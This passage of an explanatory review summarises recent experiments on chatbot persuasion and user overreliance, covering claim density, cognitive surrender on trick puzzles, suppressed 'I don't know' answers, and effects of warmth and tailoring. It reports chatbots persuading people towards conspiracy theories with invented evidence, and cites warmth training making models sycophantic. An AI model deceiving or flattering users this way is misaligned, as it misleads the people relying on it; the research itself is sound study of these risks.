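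The researchers coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI, see how each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written instead. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their average improvement of one point could have been due to chance.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length was much more effective. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

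The AI also affected how much real money people gave to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. Giving a few pence is also an easy decision.

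### Why the amount of information seems to matter

Both sets of experiments suggest that chatbots persuade largely by supplying a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, strategies that produced more checkable claims also changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

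The researchers assigned the restriction on speed and length at random, so it is strong evidence that how much the AI says matters. It is weaker evidence that factual claims are the reason, since a shorter message also has less room for examples, explanations and replies to objections. Participants' ratings give some support to the role of factual claims. Slowing the AI down lowered its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points each, but its scores for being understanding and enjoyable by only 6 or 7.

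The effect of coaching on the debaters is also consistent with this account. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim should have gained them only half a point. But each extra claim probably matters less as the total grows. The unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims than the slowed one but moved people only 4.2 points further, or less than 0.2 points per extra claim.

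Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also hedged less, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead. The advantage also probably doesn't come from people's tendency to argue less with a partner they believe is an AI, which Tomaino describes, because nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

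Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways that making more claims could be more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point a reader cares about, or readers may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The third possibility would fit the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which readers placed more trust in longer explanations.

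Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

If these results apply to practical advice, the persuasive boiler answer might be more convincing with more facts. A page of failure rates, efficiency ratings and typical repair bills could sway a homeowner more than "this is clearly the right decision", and the homeowner would have to check many figures to find a wrong one.

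### Arguing for something false

If making more claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true, a chatbot should be able to mislead people about as well as it informs them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model told to argue either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

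The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

With the first two versions, true and false arguments moved people by similar amounts on average. But arguments against a theory more often produced very large changes. With the first version, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 7% moved that far towards one. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, as the model attempted to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations.

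The instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of the false case by roughly two-thirds and left the true case about as strong as before. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o never made the case for the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% of the standard version's. On these figures, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the reduction in effect, and the conversations where the model didn't make the case account for the rest.

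Accurate claims could still mislead. The model could emphasise suspicious facts, leave out their context, or place true statements side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. Checking each claim separately would not reveal the problem.

Costello and colleagues also instructed four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and told them they could invent evidence. Belief in the theories rose by 23 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 21 with Grok 4 and 16 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theories despite its instructions. Claude was both the most persuasive and the most accurate of the three models that complied. About 41% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

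Correcting the false claims straight after the conversation reversed their effect. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points after a second chatbot conversation rebutted the claims, ending lower than it was before the first conversation. In ordinary life, someone misled by a chatbot might not be corrected until months later, or at all.

People were also more reluctant to spread a false belief than to hold it. In the experiment with the newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Perhaps people are more careful about what others will see.

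### Do these effects carry over to ordinary life?

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade but doubts this will matter as much as some people fear. In his view, changing someone's opinion is easier in a paid experiment than outside the laboratory, where a persuader must first get people's attention and then shift views they already hold. AI has made arguments almost free to produce, but campaigns must still pay to reach people. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with the cost of reaching people included, AI would cost a political campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

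Hackenburg and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their 2025 results. Long, fact-filled conversations changed the most minds, but few people may choose to have them about politics unpaid. In the 2026 experiments about opinions, the median discussion lasted 14 minutes. Participants also talked to strangers, whereas people often get advice from friends, doctors or others they already trust, who may be more persuasive than the experts in these experiments.

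The effects also fade. When the researchers recontacted participants in the 2026 experiments, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants had a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. All of these results come from people who had a few conversations at most, so they don't show what happens to someone who discusses the same subject with a chatbot every week.

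Simon's objections apply less to advice than to political campaigning. A homeowner who asks about a broken boiler has already given the chatbot their attention and probably has no settled view to defend. The advice also doesn't need to change their opinion for long, since they may order a new boiler the same afternoon. But nobody has told the chatbot to sell them one, so experiments with chatbots told to persuade probably overstate how hard it would try. It may still use persuasive techniques, as audits of ordinary conversations show.

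## How closely do people check what a chatbot tells them?

Many people accept an AI's wrong answer even when they could catch the mistake in seconds. In two sets of experiments from 2026, people followed most of the wrong answers an AI gave them, and access to the AI made them more confident. The AI in these experiments, as in many earlier ones, was wrong far more often than a good chatbot normally is.

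### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs.

The tempting answer is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, as *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) explains. If the ball costs x dollars,

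x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so x is 0.05, or 5 cents. One addition is enough to rule out the tempting answer, which makes such puzzles a good test of whether people check. Because many people have already seen the originals, Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It stated both kinds of answer confidently, with a short explanation.

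| | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed the AI after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Correct answers from the AI raised people's accuracy by about 25 points, and wrong answers lowered it by about 14. People who opened the chat were strongly inclined to accept whatever it told them (criterion c of about −1.14, last row) and were only weakly able to tell when it was wrong (discrimination d′ of about 0.62).

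People with the AI were also more confident in their answers, at 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when the AI happened to give them more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave stress that confidence rose even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. But people with the AI solved slightly more puzzles, about 51% compared with 46%, so part of their extra confidence was justified. Both groups were overconfident, by about 26 percentage points with the AI and 20 without it.

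### 73% or 80%?

Press accounts differ on how often people accepted the wrong answers. Gizmodo's *‘Cognitive Surrender’ Is a New and Useful Term* gives 80%, while Orland (2026), in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*, gives 73.2%. Both figures are in Shaw and Nave's paper. The rate was 79.8% in the first experiment and averaged 73.2% across all three, including groups they hurried or paid for accuracy. Shaw said "over 80%" in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, which is slightly too high.

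Both percentages count only puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong and the participant opened the chat. Orland mentions 73.2% alongside the total of more than 9,500 trials, which readers could mistake for the denominator. That total also includes puzzles where the AI was right, where there was no AI, and where the participant didn't open the chat. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on about half of the puzzles where the AI was wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where the AI was wrong.

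Even 42% overstates the AI's influence, because people often choose the tempting answer without help. Those who worked alone missed 54% of the puzzles. If the AI affected only people who opened the chat, the 14-point drop in accuracy came from about half of the puzzles, where accuracy fell by about 27 points. So for every 100 puzzles on which people consulted a wrong AI, they followed it on about 80 but lost only about 27 right answers as a result. They would probably have missed most of the other 53 or so anyway.

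### Surrendering and offloading

Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own judgment. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, an older term for giving a tool a limited task while continuing to direct the reasoning. A homeowner who asks a chatbot to add up three years of repair bills is offloading, while one who asks whether to replace the boiler and orders a new one because the chatbot recommends it has surrendered. Nave makes a similar comparison in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), using a calculator as his example of offloading.

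The distinction may matter for learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI for mathematics retained less knowledge. It describes calculators and spreadsheets as saving time without this loss. It attributes the difference to students surrendering their reasoning to the AI, whereas a calculator still leaves them to work out which calculation to do.

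Shaw and Nave's measure is cruder than their definition. When someone consulted the AI and its answer was wrong, they counted following it as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it for the right answer as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one. By this measure, someone who works on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrives at 10 cents and then finds that the AI agrees counts as surrendering. Someone who ignores the AI and solves the puzzle alone counts as offloading, even though they delegated none of the work.

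The measure also can't show whether people who accept a right answer checked it first. It is a reasonable measure of overreliance, but only indirect evidence of how closely people check answers.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but did not clearly make them more willing to follow the AI when it was wrong. In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the AI on every puzzle except one, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without AI, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the time limit. People who opened the chat followed wrong answers 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one. In an analysis of all three experiments together, people did defer to the AI more under time pressure, but the result was only just statistically significant.

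Shaw and Nave conclude that correct AI answers protect people from the effects of time pressure. Among people who used the chat at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the AI was right. Among those who used it once or never, it lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. However, participants chose how often to use the chat, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the combined data, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when the AI was right and when there was no AI. Correct AI answers improved accuracy, but on these figures they didn't reduce the effect of time pressure.

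Payment and feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. The others got neither payment nor feedback. The table includes d′ and c, calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
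| Followed right answers after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong answers after opening the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Puzzles solved with a right AI | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved with a wrong AI | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly less inclined to accept answers in general. This is good evidence that much of the overreliance came from a lack of effort rather than an inability to find the mistakes. People who received both still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

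Payment and feedback also improved people's accuracy without AI, so a wrong AI still left them about 19 points below what they achieved alone, compared with 12 points for the group without payment or feedback. The larger gap could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that the harm from a wrong AI shrank.

The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback had the larger effect. Feedback teaches people that the AI makes mistakes, because someone who copies a wrong answer may find out immediately. Users of ordinary chatbots rarely get such feedback.

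### Who surrendered most?

Across the three experiments, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it, compared with people of average trust. The odds were less than half as high for people one standard deviation above average in "need for cognition" (enjoyment of effortful thinking) as for people at the average, and about a third as high for people one standard deviation above average on a two-minute intelligence test.

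The link with trust doesn't show that trust caused the surrender. Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so copying the AI's answers and assuming they were right might have led some people to report more trust. Intelligent participants may have rejected wrong answers mainly because they could solve the puzzles themselves. That ability wouldn't protect them on a subject they knew nothing about. The pattern also varied between experiments. In the one on time pressure, trust predicted how often people followed the AI, but intelligence and need for cognition did not.

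The first experiment also measured "need for closure", a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People who scored higher followed the AI more often once they had opened the chat. If the result holds up, confident wording may appeal most to people who find doubt uncomfortable, but Shaw and Nave measured need for closure in only one experiment and did not vary the AI's wording.

### When people can say "I don't know"

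In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether people would rather suspend judgment than give an answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants received six questions about small visual details in films and could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

The questions were about details that rarely appear in online text, chosen so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. When asked about Agatha's signature hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, the study's model, Step 3.5 Flash, described finger waves in one reply, looped braids above the ears in another and loose waves in a third. In the film, Agatha wears a braid around her head. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the other questions correctly but failed on the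 hardest one, about a character's car.

In the first experiment (1a), people could send each question to the model. It failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used 18 recorded replies, three for each question. Experiments 2 to 4 also varied whether people could win or lose money.

| Experiment | Suspended judgment, without AI | Suspended judgment, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
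|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated suspended judgment in every experiment and made people much more confident. In Experiment 2, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

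People gave fewer correct answers in total with the AI than without it, so some must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. When no money was at stake, they were about as accurate as if they had copied every reply. One of the 18 recorded replies, which described a green turtle, was right by the researchers' own answer key, and another was partly right, so copying would have scored between 6% and 11%.

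The paper suggests that having an answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stayed the same and the AI's answer made people sure enough to pass it. The difference matters for design because a reminder that "I don't know" is acceptable might help if the threshold has fallen, but someone who is sure that Agatha had finger waves has no reason to choose that option.

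### What money changed

In the groups with money at stake, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. Answering therefore made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right.

Money made people somewhat less reliant on the AI. They asked for its help on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Experiment 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3. In all three experiments with money, people with the AI also gave more correct answers, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

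Paying people did much less to increase how often they suspended judgment. In Experiment 2 it made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, where people were reminded of the payments before every question, it raised suspension from 2% to 8% among people with the AI, still far below the 41% among people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase suspension less when people had the AI. They found no sign of this in any of the three experiments, although suspension with the AI started so low that even a small rise was proportionally large.

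Under the payment rule, people with the AI in Experiment 3 lost about 6 cents per question on average, and people without it lost about half a cent. Anyone who suspended judgment on all six questions would have lost nothing. The people with the AI were too confident, but given that confidence, their decision to answer may have been reasonable. Average confidence in the equivalent group in Experiment 2 was 73.5, and someone who is 73.5% sure should answer.

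### Advice that nobody asked for

Search engines and writing tools often show people AI answers they didn't ask for. Experiment 4 imitated this by displaying one of the recorded replies beside every question. With no money at stake, participants suspended judgment in only 1% of responses and answered correctly in only 7%, the lowest accuracy in any of the experiments.

The effect on suspension was about as large as when people had to request advice, so it doesn't depend on asking. Putting money at stake doubled accuracy to 14%, so people could sometimes disregard an answer in front of them. But that was still well below the 27% accuracy of people who saw no answer.

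### Was it unreasonable to trust the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in suspended judgment can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was almost always wrong. That would follow only if participants could have known it was unreliable, and nobody told them its error rate or whether their answers were right. A person whose usual chatbot answers most film questions correctly has good reason to expect the same from this one. People also earned only £0.30 for taking part, so many may have seen little point in thinking hard about questions such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

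The logic puzzles are stronger evidence of poor scrutiny because people had everything they needed to check the AI's answer. Still, trusting the AI would often have been a good policy. Based on the accuracy figures in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the AI would help people overall if it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 67% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without the AI.

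Shaw says that cognitive surrender can improve accuracy and speed. He told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the experiments demonstrate surrender cleanly but don't give a full picture of everyday AI use. The planted errors were also unusually hard to notice because each matched people's intuition. An AI that gave a less intuitive wrong answer, such as 40 cents for the price of the ball, would probably have fooled far fewer people.

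The AI was right too rarely on the film questions for a similar calculation. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that suspended judgment might fall less with a more reliable AI.

### What a test of wording would need

Neither set of experiments shows that persuasive wording makes people less careful. Shaw and Nave's AI always sounded confident, and most of the recorded film replies were flat statements with supporting details, such as the claim that a character's pet dove symbolised peace and hope. The researchers compared people who had an AI with people who didn't, so the availability of an answer alone could explain all of the effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about human-like behaviour, which Shaw and Nave did not test as a cause of surrender.

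To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need to compare AI answers that differ only in how they are written. The plain and persuasive versions should make the same recommendation, give the same facts and be about the same length, and researchers should randomly pair each style with right and wrong answers. A separate group without AI would show how well people do alone. Asking all participants for their own answer first could also show this, but it can make them more careful. Participants should also be able to suspend judgment and look things up, and researchers should record whether they do either.

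The test would also need a hedged version of the answers, which might lead people to suspend judgment more often. When people had the AI and no money at stake, they suspended judgment on only 1% to 6% of the film questions, so more persuasive wording could hardly have lowered that figure.

The experiment would need many more people if the chatbot's error rate were realistic. Suppose that persuasive wording raises acceptance of wrong answers from 75% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 judgments of wrong answers for each version of the wording. If each person saw 20 answers, that would take 110 people per version if half the answers were wrong, but about 550 if only one in ten were. The real numbers would be higher, because judgments by the same person tend to be similar.

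Shaw recommends that researchers let people decide when and how to consult a live chatbot, instead of showing them a ready-made answer. This is more realistic, but it makes wording harder to study, because a live chatbot phrases each reply differently and people who never open the chat don't see its replies. One solution would be to assign people to a live chatbot instructed to write in either a plain or a persuasive style, then compare the two groups, including people who never used the chatbot. The measured effect would be smaller, since the style can't influence people who don't read the replies, but it would be closer to what a developer could expect from changing how a real chatbot writes.

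## Does a warm or personal manner make people less careful?

A conversational style seems to make false information more believable. Warmth and personal references have smaller and less consistent effects, and in one experiment each made a chatbot less persuasive. So far, there is little evidence that a friendly manner stops people from checking answers.

Researchers can vary at least three parts of a chatbot's manner separately. Conversational style means replying like a partner in a dialogue rather than a page of reference material. Warmth means friendliness, such as praise, enthusiasm and emojis. Tailoring means using what the chatbot knows about the user. Asked about the boiler, a conversational chatbot might begin "So it's broken down twice now? Let's work out what to do." A warm one might add "Great question!" and a smiling face. One that tailored its answer might mention that the homeowner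 works from home and needs heating all day, which, unlike praise, is relevant to the decision.

### False health advice in a conversational style

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list, received false information in either a more or a less conversational style, then rated the chatbot's credibility. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

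A highly conversational chatbot made even blatantly false information seem more credible. It also weakened what Liao and Sundar call the "negative machine heuristic", people's tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgment. McVerry gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Because everyone in the experiment received false information, it can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more willing to believe both. An earlier experiment by Anderl and colleagues (2024) suggests that people may also become worse at telling them apart. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that people in that earlier experiment judged information more credible in a conversation than as static text, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies.

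Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could verify the information. Some had no way to check it, some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check, and some had to click one before continuing. The icon made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and those who verified were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of participants verified the health claim when they had the option, though those who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start. Participants were only trying out an assistant, and might take more care if they were treating an illness of their own.

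### Warmth when people can search the web

Outside such experiments, people who doubt a chatbot can check other sources. Yazan and colleagues included this option in a study that gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, along with answers from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, open a Google search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

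About half of the participants used a warm chatbot. It gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the subject further. People rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so they found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking varied mostly from person to person. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one.

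The chatbot's mistakes still misled people who could search the web. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose wrong answers that are common online. One question was which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and many websites credit elephants instead. The chatbot's wrong answer was elephants, so someone who checked could easily find a page with the same answer. The web would be a better check on most everyday questions.

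Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing would then have a 67% chance. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth subconsciously nudges people towards the chatbot when conflicting sources leave them unsure. However, warmth also increased the odds of agreeing with right answers, by about 1.9 times (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people more willing to accept any answer without making errors harder to spot.

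It is uncertain whether a chatbot's warmth affects how much people agree with its answers. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, the effect was not significant (p = 0.077). They also adjusted for how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot, but people rated this only after reading its answer. If warmth changed those ratings, the adjustment could have distorted the estimate of its effect.

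Warmth didn't detectably change people's accuracy, perhaps because each question had four options. Someone who would have chosen a wrong answer anyway is no less accurate if they choose the chatbot's wrong answer instead.

Knowing about AI seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues measured "chatbot literacy" by asking people how familiar they were with seven terms, including "prompt", "token" and "hallucination" (a plausible but false answer from a model). People who scored one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the average scorer's odds of answering correctly. They didn't check more often, so the researchers suggest that they were better at judging what they found. That is plausible, but the extension recorded only which pages people opened, not how they judged them.

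The sample was probably more careful than the general public. Most people who started the survey left after learning they had to install the extension. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, which is how a very trusting user would behave.

### Warmth and tailoring against expert advice

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested warmth and tailoring together in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city that was planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks,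 and answered both questions again.

Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added greetings, praise and emojis. The tailored versions mentioned the person's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from that field.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
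| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54.2% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 | 56.4% |

The plainest assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring weakened this effect by 7 to 8 points, but the assistant with both features was not significantly less persuasive than the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may look like an attempt to persuade, that analogies may dilute the arguments, and that personal references may seem out of place in a neutral tone, but they tested none of these explanations. Averaged over the whole experiment, neither warmth nor tailoring had a significant effect, so the pattern needs to be replicated before designers act on it.

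The weak effect of tailoring does fit the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalisation added very little.

The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to people's decisions. Whichever version of the assistant they used, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. But each group contained only about 70 initial approvers, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

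The high switching rate doesn't measure carelessness, because the budget had no right answer and people had nothing at stake. Every reply also ended by encouraging them to reconsider the budget. The study had no comparison group in which the assistant didn't argue against the experts, so some people may have switched just because they had second thoughts.

Both experiments held the substance of the answers constant, which isolates the effect of manner but may leave out the greater danger of warmth. Yazan and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A homeowner who asks a warm chatbot about the boiler might then get worse advice as well as a friendlier tone.

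### Five days of tailored advice

Tailoring might matter more as a chatbot gathers more information about someone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues compared three groups over five daily conversations about relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. A second group's chatbot received a profile from a long survey of the person's background, values and interests. The control group's chatbot had no personal information. After each conversation, people rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they would act on that day's advice.

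In the first session, people using the tailored chatbots were less willing to act on the advice than the control group, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues report these gaps as effect sizes (d) of −0.35 and −0.41, which usually count as small to moderate. However, they divided each gap by the variation left after accounting for stable differences between people. Dividing by the full spread of ratings, which is more usual, would give smaller effect sizes.

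One proposed explanation is that people resented a chatbot that seemed to know them before they had built any rapport. That could apply to the survey group but not to the memory group, whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on at the first session, only instructions about how to personalise its replies. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in instructions may explain the gap. The result is therefore good evidence that personalised chatbots don't automatically win people over, but weak evidence that personal information puts them off.

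Willingness to act on the advice rose in all three groups. In the control group it rose by about 0.08 points per session, or roughly 0.3 points over the five days, nearly as much as the initial gaps. It rose faster in the survey group than in the control group, making up about half of the survey group's deficit, but not detectably faster in the memory group. Some of the increase may be due to the topics, which included describing an ideal relationship and planning a difficult conversation. Advice about a planned conversation is easier to act on.

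A separate task at the end measured reliance more directly, by testing whether people acted on advice rather than asking whether they would. People listed uses for a paperclip and could earn a bonus for each one that was physically possible. An assistant offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People in the tailored groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did, with differences of less than 0.2 per person. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that tailoring didn't make people less careful, although an impossible use for a paperclip is much easier to spot than bad relationship advice.

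People may have become less guarded about their own information. They disclosed more about themselves with each session, and disclosures rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Yet people whose chatbot had this memory didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did, so they may not have noticed how much more they were sharing.

### Does manner change trust or reliance?

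A change in manner can lower trust without reducing a chatbot's influence. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and UK talk for three minutes with one of eight chatbots that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give.

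Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. Yet people trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them.

Across all participants, each extra point of trust was associated with about €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Based on those figures, the pessimistic chatbots' lower ratings should have reduced donations by about 55 cents per person, but donations did not fall. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have given money to relieve the bad mood the chatbot had put them in, but they did not test this. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would have missed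 this kind of influence.

The experiment is a poor test of whether an authoritative manner persuades people, because many didn't notice it. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether a chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter answered correctly when the chatbot was optimistic and submissive.

In the flood-barrier experiment, neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed trust, though both affected confidence in the experts. Among people who knew more about AI, lower trust went with greater reliance. They rated the assistant as less honest and impartial but were more likely to reject the budget after hearing its arguments. In the web-search experiment, people who knew more about AI did better when the chatbot was wrong. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since rejecting the budget wasn't a mistake. But both experiments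 had people rate their own knowledge of the same seven terms, so the scores may partly reflect confidence.

People's existing trust in chatbots seems to matter more than the chatbot's manner. In the web-search experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites and more likely to agree with wrong answers. Shaw and Nave found a similar link between trust and cognitive surrender. Both findings are weakened by the fact that people reported their trust only after the task.

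## What helps people judge confident answers, and at what cost?

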